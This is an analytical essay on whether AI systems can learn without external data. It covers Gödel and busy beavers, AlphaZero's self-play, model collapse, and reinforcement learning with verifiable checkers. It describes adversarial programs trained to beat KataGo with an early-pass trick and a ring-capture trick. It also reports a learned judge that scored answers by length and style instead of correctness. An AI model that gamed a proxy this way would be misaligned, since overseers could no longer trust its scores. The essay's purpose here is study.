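
I think these objections succeed against Chaitin's general claim, but a narrower version still holds. To determine $n$ digits of $\Omega$, a system of true axioms must have a complexity of at least $n - c$ bits, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the language.

### Whether a new axiom is external data

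Mathematicians can go beyond ZFC by adopting new axioms. One such axiom could state the true value of BB(215). Oscar Cunningham observed that adding it to Peano arithmetic, a much weaker system than ZFC, would be enough to prove that ZFC is consistent.

If a stranger told us that value, it would not be external data under our definition, because the rules for Turing machines already determine it. The test with a sealed copy gives a less clear answer. A copy that can take any finite number of steps will eventually hold the right number, but it cannot prove from ZFC that the number is right. Only a copy that could finish infinitely many steps could check it directly. So a true message could be useful to a system even though it reports only a logical fact, because the system could not have proved that fact from its axioms. But it's not clear who could send such a message. The philosopher John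 Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see truths that no machine can prove, but their argument requires people to know that the axioms are consistent, and most logicians reject it.

Whether a system could choose good axioms without outside help depends on how people justify axioms. Gödel argued that mathematicians can accept an axiom for its consequences, much as physicists accept a theory. Goodstein's theorem illustrates this. It concerns sequences that start with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, but starting from 4, it takes more than $10^{121{,}000{,}000}$ steps to reach zero. Axioms about infinite sets prove that every such sequence ends at zero. As Exame's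 *O enigma matemático em que números explodem sem parar* (2026) recounts, Jeff Paris and Laurie Kirby showed in 1982 that Peano's axioms cannot prove this. Mathematicians can check many other consequences of the stronger axioms against calculations, and a machine could do the same without external data. Agreement would support the axioms but would not prove them.

Gödel also believed that people have an intuition of mathematical objects that can make some axioms seem obviously true. Someone who believes the axioms of ZFC on these grounds should also believe that they are consistent, then that ZFC is still consistent when this belief is added as an axiom, and so on. Turing studied such chains in 1939. He proved that every true statement of the form "this machine never halts" becomes provable in some extension, but choosing the right extension can be as hard as answering the original question.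 It is unclear where mathematical intuitions come from. If they come partly from counting and handling physical objects, external data had some role in choosing the axioms, even though no single observation tests them.

Carnap held instead that axioms are conventions that people adopt because they are useful, so a new axiom would need no evidence. This seems plausible for some questions about infinite sets, but much less so for halting. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". The larger system proves that the 215-state machine halts, but the machine would run forever, whichever axioms people adopted.

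Coin tosses are a case in which external data do justify an axiom. If we toss a coin a million times, the chance that the resulting string has a complexity of 10,020 bits or less is below $2^{-989{,}000}$. We can therefore be practically certain that its complexity exceeds 10,020 bits. Our example system $T$ cannot prove this, but we could add it as an axiom. Laurent Bienvenu and colleagues showed in 2014 that axioms obtained this way do not help with other questions. Any fixed statement that becomes provable with high probability after adding them was already provable without them.

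### Facts that are only too expensive

Most of the logical facts that people don't know can still be derived from the axioms. If a machine halts, a complete record of its run proves that it does, however long the record is. The 314-trillionth digit of pi could likewise always be derived, but computing it was once impractical. Limits on proof and limits on computing time can both affect a single problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts if and only if the conjecture is false. If we knew the value of BB(25), we could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps. The number is far too large for this to be practical, though the conjecture might still have a short proof.

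Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome much faster than by running it. Rule 30, the cellular automaton on which neural networks made no progress, appears to be an example. In 2019 Wolfram offered \$10,000 to anyone who could settle whether finding the nth cell of its middle column takes work at least proportional to n. Such claims are hard to prove because someone may find a shortcut later, as researchers did for many Turing machines. But some limits on shortcuts are certain, because Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that enough extra time always lets a machine solve more problems. For example, a machine can solve some problems in about $n^3$ steps that no machine can solve in about $n^2$.

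Predicting an irreducible process takes a lot of computation but no external data beyond the starting state. In the Game of Life, anyone with enough time can work out what the board looks like after a million steps. But no program can determine for every pattern whether it will ever die out, because Life can simulate any Turing machine. Similarly, if Antihydra halts, a long enough run will show that it does, but if it runs forever, nobody knows whether ZFC can prove that.

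## How a program gained skill from rules alone: AlphaZero

The rules of chess and Go logically determine which side should win from a given position. Unlike some busy beaver numbers, the answer can always be computed in principle. If games have a maximum length, a position has finitely many continuations, and a program could check them all. In practice, Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many to search, so a good player has to judge positions without following every line to the end.

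In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board wins. The company DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that was trained without any human games.

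### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position $s$ and outputs $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $p$ is a probability for each possible move and $v$ is an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The parameters $\theta$ start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At every position in a simulation, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

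$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions the move has led to, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $k$ is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position the search has not yet examined, the network estimates its value. If the game is over, the rules determine the value instead. The program then updates $Q$ for every move made in that simulation.

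Suppose there are two legal moves, $k$ is 1, and the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%. After 100 simulations, the program has tried A 80 times with an average value of 0.10, and B 20 times with an average of 0.15. The formula gives about 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B, so the next simulation tries B. In this way, a move that the network underrated can overtake the one it rated highest.

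The program mostly plays the moves that its simulations visited most often, with some randomness for variety. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities $p$ and the search's probabilities $\pi$, and the third keeps the parameters small. If the network gave a move a 10% probability but 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations went to it, the new target is 75%. The updated network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats.

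### From Go to chess and shogi

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days then beat AlphaGo Master, which had been trained first on human games and had won 60–0 online against top professionals.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

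AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In the first chess match, reported in 2017, it beat the leading program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. According to chess24, critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and couldn't manage its own time because it was given a fixed minute per move. The final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), addressed these objections with a 1,000-game match under conditions much closer to those of a computer chess championship.

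| Program and game | Training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million games, 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | won 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 29 million games, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | won 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games, 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games, 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | won 61% of games |

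The short training times understate the computation involved, because AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips and trained the network on another 16. During matches it ran on four such chips and examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It still won when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

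### How search improves the player

A program that starts with random evaluations and trains on its own games can improve, rather than only reinforce its mistakes. A much simpler game shows why. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the network is untrained and the search looks only one move ahead.

With one, two or three counters left, the search finds an immediate win, and the network learns in training that these piles are wins for the player to move. In the next round, the search finds that every move from a pile of four leaves the opponent with a pile that the network now rates as a win, so four is a loss. In the round after that, the search finds that a player with five, six or seven counters can win by leaving four. These judgments all follow from the rule about the last counter, and each round extends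 them to larger piles until the network has learned that multiples of four are losses.

In Go, the search looks much further ahead but still covers only a tiny part of the possible games. Even so, the program plays far better with search than with the network alone. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. Taken literally, the gap between the two ratings means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. So at the end of training, the search was still finding better moves than the network could by itself.

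The network had also learned much of what earlier searches had found. Without looking ahead, it was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144.

AlphaGo Zero approximated a method called policy iteration, which guarantees that no round makes the player worse if the value of every position is calculated exactly. A neural network's estimates contain errors, so AlphaGo Zero had no such guarantee. Its search averaged the estimates for many positions, which canceled out some of the errors. As a further safeguard, each new network played 400 games against the current best one and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. AlphaZero kept improving without this test.

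### Where the information in the weights came from

Finzi and colleagues say it is surprisingly tricky to identify where the information in AlphaZero's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) comes from. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit in a short program. With a fixed starting value for its random numbers, that program could repeat the training and print the weights. The weights' Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints them, is therefore no greater than the length of this program, even if there are many millions of weights.

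Levin's alternative measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time, hardly changes this. If training took $10^{24}$ elementary steps, the logarithm would add only about 80 bits. Neither measure distinguishes much between a novice with the rulebook and the strongest player in the world. Epiplexity, which measures learnable structure, is meant to capture that difference.

The programmers provided more than the rules. The network's grid-like layout matched the board, and AlphaGo Zero used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. Two changes to the network's design, one of them borrowed from image recognition, each improved AlphaGo Zero by about 600 Elo points. AlphaZero did without the symmetries. Silver and colleagues also gave it the same network design and nearly all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, so the design can't contain much knowledge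 specific to chess openings.

The random numbers don't explain the skill either, because independent training runs reached similar strength. That leaves the computation itself, which worked out consequences of the rules and stored them in the weights. The network must have learned patterns that carry over to positions that never came up in training, not just a list of positions and results. *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible chess positions at $10^{47}$. Even at 500 positions a game, 44 million games would cover fewer than one in $10^{36}$ of them.

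### What was new to people

Some of what AlphaGo Zero learned was already centuries old. It rediscovered standard corner sequences, then came to favour variations that professionals had not known. It learned "ladders" only late in its training, although beginners are taught these long capturing sequences early. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts had also emerged in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game.

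Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They represented a concept as a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network, and looked for directions that scored higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected. To test whether each concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating the concept and checked whether that version improved on other positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

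Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles. The researchers never named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
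| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the black king so much that White could later come out ahead by giving up the queen, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

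This is good evidence that AlphaZero found ideas that were new even to the best players, but weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was tiny and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped separate the two explanations. The study also counted answers as correct when they matched AlphaZero's choices, which are very strong but not proven to be best.

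### What self-play missed

The clearest evidence that self-taught programs have gaps comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learns by self-play but uses some hand-designed inputs. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against KataGo instead of itself. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

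The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked this tactic and trained a new adversary, which learned to capture a large group of KataGo's stones arranged in a ring. It won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human.

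Both adversaries lose to amateurs, so they exploit specific blunders rather than playing well. Human experts can learn the ring strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs. The weakness isn't unique to KataGo, since another team's adversary won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that ran 800 simulations per move.

In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A real program stops after a finite number of games and mostly trains on positions from games between strong copies of itself. If those copies rarely build such rings, the network gets little training in evaluating them, which may be why KataGo handled them badly.

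In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training against repeated rounds of new adversaries, and changing the network's design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the successful new attacks were further variations on the ring.

These failures occurred because KataGo's search did not cover the right positions, and they do not show that self-play needed external data. KataGo's weaknesses follow from its own parameters and the rules of Go, so a copy with unlimited time could have found and corrected them without any contact with the world. The adversary found some of them through more computation of a different kind.

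### Why games are a favourable case

In chess and Go, the rules determine everything that matters to the result. A simulated game is therefore a real game, and AlphaZero could learn as much from 44 million simulated games as from 44 million played on physical boards. The rules also specify exactly which moves are legal and who has won, so errors in how the program represents the game can't build up unnoticed from one round to the next.

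Contingent facts matter when the aim is to beat a particular person rather than to play well. Schut and colleagues note that human players exploit an opponent's tiredness, shortage of time or limited skill, whereas AlphaZero trains to play optimally. A program can't work out from the rules of chess which openings a certain grandmaster prepares badly. To exploit that weakness, it would need records of the grandmaster's games, which are external data.

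## When a language model learns from its own output, with and without a checker

AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess determined who won each one. A language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, can also write its own training material, but no set of rules determines whether its essays are accurate. Whether this training helps depends largely on having a checker, a program or procedure that tests whether an answer is correct.

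### Copies of copies

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied the loop without a checker. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for those articles, trained the next model on the replacement, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The loss of variety and accuracy in such a loop is called model collapse. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original text in every round of training.

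A bell curve shows how this happens. Suppose we fit one to 100 measurements, draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away, and fit again. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean fits the sample slightly better than the true mean does, so the variance comes out slightly too small. With $n$ numbers per generation,

$$\mathbb E\left[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2\right] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2.$$

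With 100 numbers, the expected loss is 1% a generation, which leaves an average of $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of the variance after 100 generations. A few runs that keep much more raise that average, and the median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100, the usual correction, keeps the expected variance constant, but the median run still ends with about 36%.

The loss of variance affects rare values most. A value at least three standard deviations from the mean originally turns up about once in 370 draws. When 37% of the variance is left, a value at least the same distance from the mean turns up about once in 1.4 million draws, ignoring any drift in the mean.

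Zenil and colleagues, whose paper on the limits of language models came up earlier, prove a similar result for words. They measure diversity by the chance that two randomly drawn words differ. If each generation consists of $N$ words drawn at the previous generation's frequencies, diversity falls on average by a fraction $1/N$ per generation. A word that isn't drawn in one generation has a frequency of zero, so it can never be drawn again.

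### Keeping the original data

These calculations assume that each generation discards all earlier data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that data usually accumulate, since people add machine-written pages to the web without deleting what was already there. When each model trained on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far, the error stayed below a fixed limit however many generations passed.

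The bell curve shows why. For simplicity, suppose we know the variance is 1 and refit only the mean, again with 100 numbers per generation. If we discard the old data, each generation adds a new sampling error with a variance of 1/100, so after 100 generations their combined variance is 1. The fitted mean is then typically off by about one standard deviation of the original measurements.

If we keep everything, the $k$th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the data, so its sampling error moves the mean only $1/k$ as far. The variance of the total error after $m$ generations is

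$$\frac{1}{100}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac{1}{m^2}\right) < \frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 0.0164.$$

The typical error never exceeds 0.13, compared with 0.10 for the first fit. Later generations add little error, but they don't improve the estimate either, because the best estimate of the mean came from the original measurements.

Even a shrinking share of original data can be enough to eliminate the error. In another model by Zenil and colleagues, each generation learns from a mixture of the original distribution and the previous generation's. If the original's share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the initial error is left after 99 generations, and the error keeps shrinking toward zero. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size. The results differ because the first series of shares adds up to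 infinity, while the second has a finite sum.

### Closed and open loops

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, explain collapse with the data processing inequality. They call a loop information-closed if each model depends only on the previous model and on random numbers unrelated to the task. The model's information about the task can then never increase, as we saw in the opening section. They call a loop information-open if it also contains an external signal $S$ that carries information about the task. With $X$ for what the model should learn and $Z_t$ for the model after $t$ rounds, the limit becomes

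$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t).$$

The last term is how much an observer who already has the model would learn about $X$ from the signal. If that term is zero, the loop is closed.

In their own example, they trained a language model to judge whether replies met a user's requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to guess the requirements from the conversation, and each round of training used its own earlier verdicts. It accepted a smaller share of the replies each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the replies had stayed the same. Each criticism looked plausible on its own, so nothing inside the training loop revealed the problem.

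What a user wants is a contingent fact, so the inequality does limit this judge, which can't learn more about users from its own verdicts. But the inequality doesn't imply that the judge must get worse, because a perfect copy would lose nothing. Li and colleagues attribute the actual losses to finite samples and imperfect training, as in the bell-curve example. According to its title, a 2025 paper by Fu and colleagues, cited in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), proves that self-verification prevents collapse. Such a result would be compatible with the inequality, which doesn't rule out preventing a loss.

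A language model can become more accurate about logical facts by training on its own output, without new data from outside. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions in mathematics. It is right 60% of the time on 80 of them and 40% of the time on the other 20, so its overall accuracy is 56%. It then answers every question 101 times and trains on its own majority answers, which are right about 98% of the time for the first group and about 2% of the time for the second. If the model learns these answers perfectly, its accuracy rises to about 79%.

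This doesn't violate the inequality, because the answers have zero entropy, so both sides are zero. But the gain happens only once. The model is now confident in its mistakes, so repeating the procedure will correct few of them. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, the performance of R-Zero, which trains on majority answers, peaked early and then declined.

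*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount they changed per round fell by 55%. Adding a single verification step in the third round made the changes larger again. That increase is stronger evidence of failure than the fall alone, which is weak evidence because a good essay should also change less with each revision.

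### Zenil's argument about self-improvement

Zenil and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that language models cannot bring about an intelligence explosion just by retraining on their own output. The usual training objective rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training text. If a model with distribution $Q$ wrote that text, a successor with distribution $R$ has an expected loss of

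$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $R$ is from $Q$ and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. Any improvement has to come from something else, such as a test that decides which outputs to keep.

One proposal is to add symbolic model synthesis, in which a system writes its hypotheses as programs, equations or other explicit structures that it can run and test. One experiment used 48 sequences of zeros and ones generated by short rules. Given the first 16 digits of each sequence, a small neural network predicted the next 64 with 54% accuracy, while averaging the predictions of all the candidate rules that fitted those 16 digits gave 75%. But the candidates always included the true rule, so the experiment shows the value of searching the right list of rules more than any general weakness of neural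 networks.

In another test, 26 language models predicted sequences of digits. On its worst sequence, each model did worse than a simple formula that only counts how often each digit has appeared. The gap was larger than it could be for the researchers' ideal predictor, which searches over programs. The researchers limit their conclusion to this task and this way of presenting it. The result suggests that these models are not ideal predictors, but it provides little evidence about whether they could improve themselves.

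In the original version of the paper, Zenil and colleagues treated a vanishing share of outside data as leading to degeneration. In the current version, they accept that a model can stay accurate as that share goes to zero. They also accept that a neural network that learned to build and test explicit models would meet the requirement without a separate symbolic component. Wan and Mei had argued that lowering a language model's loss can amount to finding shorter programs for the text. Zenil and colleagues now treat this work as complementary to their own, though they say it relies on more than the training objective.

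This makes the argument easier to accept, but it also means the argument rules out much less. The formula above shows that there is no reason to expect a model that only imitates itself to improve. Developers who want a model to improve therefore combine generation with some kind of test, which the current paper's argument does not rule out.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The most common way to add a test is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a problem and writes many attempts, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a calculation, the program compares the final number with a known answer. For software it runs tests, and for a formal proof it runs a proof checker. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

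$$\mathbb E\left[\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives attempt $y$ on problem $x$, $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward on that problem. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that raises the attempt's probability fastest. Training makes attempts with rewards above the baseline more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

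Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some theorem once in 1,000 tries. The chance that it finds at least one in 5,000 independent tries is

$$1-0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

On average it finds five valid proofs. The average reward is then 0.001, so each valid proof gets a weight of 0.999 and each failure a weight of −0.001. The update pushes each success up about a thousand times as hard as it pushes each failure down. If further rounds raise the success rate to one in ten, 48 tries give the same 99.3% chance.

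If all the attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. But the model may still be able to prove the theorem, since a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,700 would fail 5,000 times in a row about 5% of the time. *NOVA* (2026) treats loops of generating, filtering and retraining as this kind of sampling problem, and draws on statistical methods for estimating the probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared.

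A model trained to reproduce a worked solution has to learn arbitrary details that a checker doesn't require. If a problem has 1,024 equally good proofs, specifying one of them takes 10 bits, and those bits have nothing to do with whether the proof is valid. A checker that only marks proofs right or wrong accepts any of them. Li and colleagues think this helps explain why skills learned from right-or-wrong verdicts often carry over to other subjects.

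The verdicts don't have to be perfectly reliable. In one of their projects, a language model judged whether replies met several requirements. It scored 1,000 replies 16 times each, and its detailed verdicts were identical all 16 times for only 24% of the replies. Training on those verdicts still worked well, probably because random errors tend to cancel out.

Consistent errors are more dangerous. In another project, the researchers trained a judge of mathematical solutions on correct examples that all came from one family of models and incorrect examples that all came from another. The correct examples were longer, and the judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training score kept rising after its accuracy on a balanced test had stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. The researchers fixed the problem by mixing the sources.

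### Whether training adds abilities or only raises the odds

In the example above, the model could already find the proof before training, though only once in 1,000 tries. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is generally true. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training, and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but as $k$ grew, the original models caught up and then overtook them.

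An invented example with two problems shows how that can happen:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one try | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, one try | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average, one try | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average, at least one success in 500 tries | 99.7% | 52% |

Training has made the model much better at A but almost eliminated the unusual approach that sometimes solved B. This loss of variety is milder than in model collapse, but a checker does not automatically prevent it. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied made models more efficient at finding solutions the untrained model could already find, but did not produce new kinds of reasoning.

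An experiment in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows the difference between searching faster and being able to solve more. A program with no neural network had to repair small pieces of logical code until their outputs matched a hidden table. In the largest version, its permitted edits could produce 2,187 different tables. Trying candidates in order took 1,094 calls to the checker on average. When each rejection came with a counterexample, so that the program could skip other candidates with the same fault, the average fell to 10.4. Both methods solved the same 2,187 tasks, and the program could produce further tables only if it was allowed to edit more of the code. Lu cautions that fewer calls do not mean proportionally less computation, because the program still has to go through the candidates it skips.

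Longer training has produced contrary evidence. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles, with measures to preserve the variety of its answers. The trained model outperformed the starting model at many values of $k$, including on some tasks where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Wen and colleagues (2025) also objected that a model given many attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. When they required sound reasoning as well, the trained models kept their advantage at large $k$. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand, and programming tests are harder to pass by luck, so correct answers reached through bad reasoning probably don't explain their whole result.

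I think part of the dispute disappears if we ask whether a model could write a proof in a practical number of attempts, rather than whether it could ever write it. A standard language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts even a bad model would eventually write every proof that fits its length limit. The claim that the untrained model could already write such a proof is then always true, which makes it uninformative.

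Suppose a proof needs 30 steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. It succeeds about once in a billion tries. Now suppose the model trains on three-step problems, which it initially solves one time in eight, and its success rate per step rises to 90%. If this carries over to longer proofs, the model completes the 30-step proof about 4% of the time. No single step is new, but a proof that was practically unreachable now takes a few dozen attempts. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the training they tested mostly did not bring such unreachable problems within reach, while ProRL suggests that training can.

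### Letting the model set its own problems

In most of this work, people still write the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues instead had one language model both propose short programming tasks and try to solve them, while ordinary Python software ran the code and checked the answers. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* describes the three kinds of task. The model must work out a program's output from its input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that matches example inputs and outputs.

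The proposing role receives a larger reward for harder tasks, but none for tasks the solving role always or never gets right. Zhao and colleagues report that their model did better overall in programming and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text.

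When a model sets its own problems, they can deteriorate much as text does when a model trains on its own writing. Zhao and colleagues found that their model tended to propose trivial tasks, such as a program that just returns its input. The Python checker would grade every answer to such tasks accurately, but the solver would learn nothing. AlphaZero was less prone to this problem because it always played against a copy of itself, so the games became harder as it improved.

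Wei Liu and colleagues, who wrote the paper on learnable information, had models of different sizes propose such tasks and trained other models on them. They then estimated the tasks' epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with a given computing budget can learn. Stronger models proposed tasks with higher epiplexity. As the models trained on the tasks got larger, the estimate first rose and then fell, which Liu and colleagues attribute to large models memorising the data instead of finding the structure. Writing programs from examples had much higher epiplexity than the other two kinds of task.

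Liu and colleagues then ran the whole loop for several rounds. The estimates swung sharply up and down, the solver got worse, and the proposed tasks became repetitive. They conclude that a lasting loop needs tasks that keep pace with the solver, growing amounts of computation, and information from outside.

The experiments support the first of these requirements best. The experiments were small, and the researchers note that epiplexity is a recent measure that few others have tested. The argument for outside information is that a closed loop is limited by what it already contains. That limit is very loose for programming puzzles, because the rules of Python determine the answers to an unlimited supply of them. The loop lacked a good way to choose among these puzzles. Outside documents may be a convenient source of ideas for tasks, but the experiments don't show that they are necessary.

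### Whether a checker is external data

Li and colleagues call proof checkers and software tests external signals, and say that a loop can improve a model only if it contains such a signal. I think this is right for some checkers but wrong for proof checkers. The argument that follows is mine.

A proof checker is a fixed program. Its verdict on a proof depends only on its code and on the proof, and a system can hold a copy of the code. Call the checker's code $V$. If the model also proposes the theorems, everything in the loop follows from the starting model $Z_0$, the code $V$ and some random numbers that have nothing to do with the subject. So after any number of rounds $t$,

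$$I(X;Z_t) \le I(X;Z_0,V) \le I(X;Z_0)+H(V).$$

The inequality of Li and colleagues has a term for the signal in every round, but this version shows that the total information the checker contributes can't exceed $H(V)$, the entropy of its code. If a million bits are enough to specify the code, a billion rounds of checking can add at most a million bits about anything. If the system held the code from the start, the checking adds none.

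Such verdicts are also not external data under the sealed-copy test in the opening section. The same is true of the results from the Python software in Absolute Zero, as long as the programs it runs don't depend on the time or anything else outside the computer.

The checker adds computation. In the example of the model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries, someone who knows only that rate has about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether each attempt succeeds, or 57 bits for all 5,000 attempts. Running the checker removes that uncertainty. A reasoner who saw every consequence at once would have had none to begin with. Training then stores some of the result in the model's parameters, so the model is more likely to find a proof next time without repeating the whole search.

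Li and colleagues could reply that "external" only means independent of the model's current beliefs. This is roughly one of their definitions, and a proof checker meets it because it can't drift as their judge did. That independence explains why such training works. But their formal condition for an open loop is that the signal carries information about $X$ beyond the data already available, and for a logical fact there is no such information to add. A model that teaches itself to prove theorems with a built-in checker can therefore improve even though its loop is closed by the formal condition.

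Other checkers do bring in external data. The program in Lu's experiment could not see the table it had to match and had no information that determined which of the 2,187 possible tables was correct. If all were equally likely, the checker's replies had to supply about 11 bits. Rejecting the first guess without a counterexample rules out only one table and supplies less than 0.001 bits, so counterexamples greatly reduce the number of calls needed. Zenil and colleagues compared a model that trained on its own continuations of a sequence with versions that also received true digits from an outside source. After 14 rounds, the model without outside digits was still at 54% accuracy, while the others had reached 99% and 100%. They call the source of the digits a verifier, but it supplied measurements, so the experiment does not show what a proof checker would contribute.

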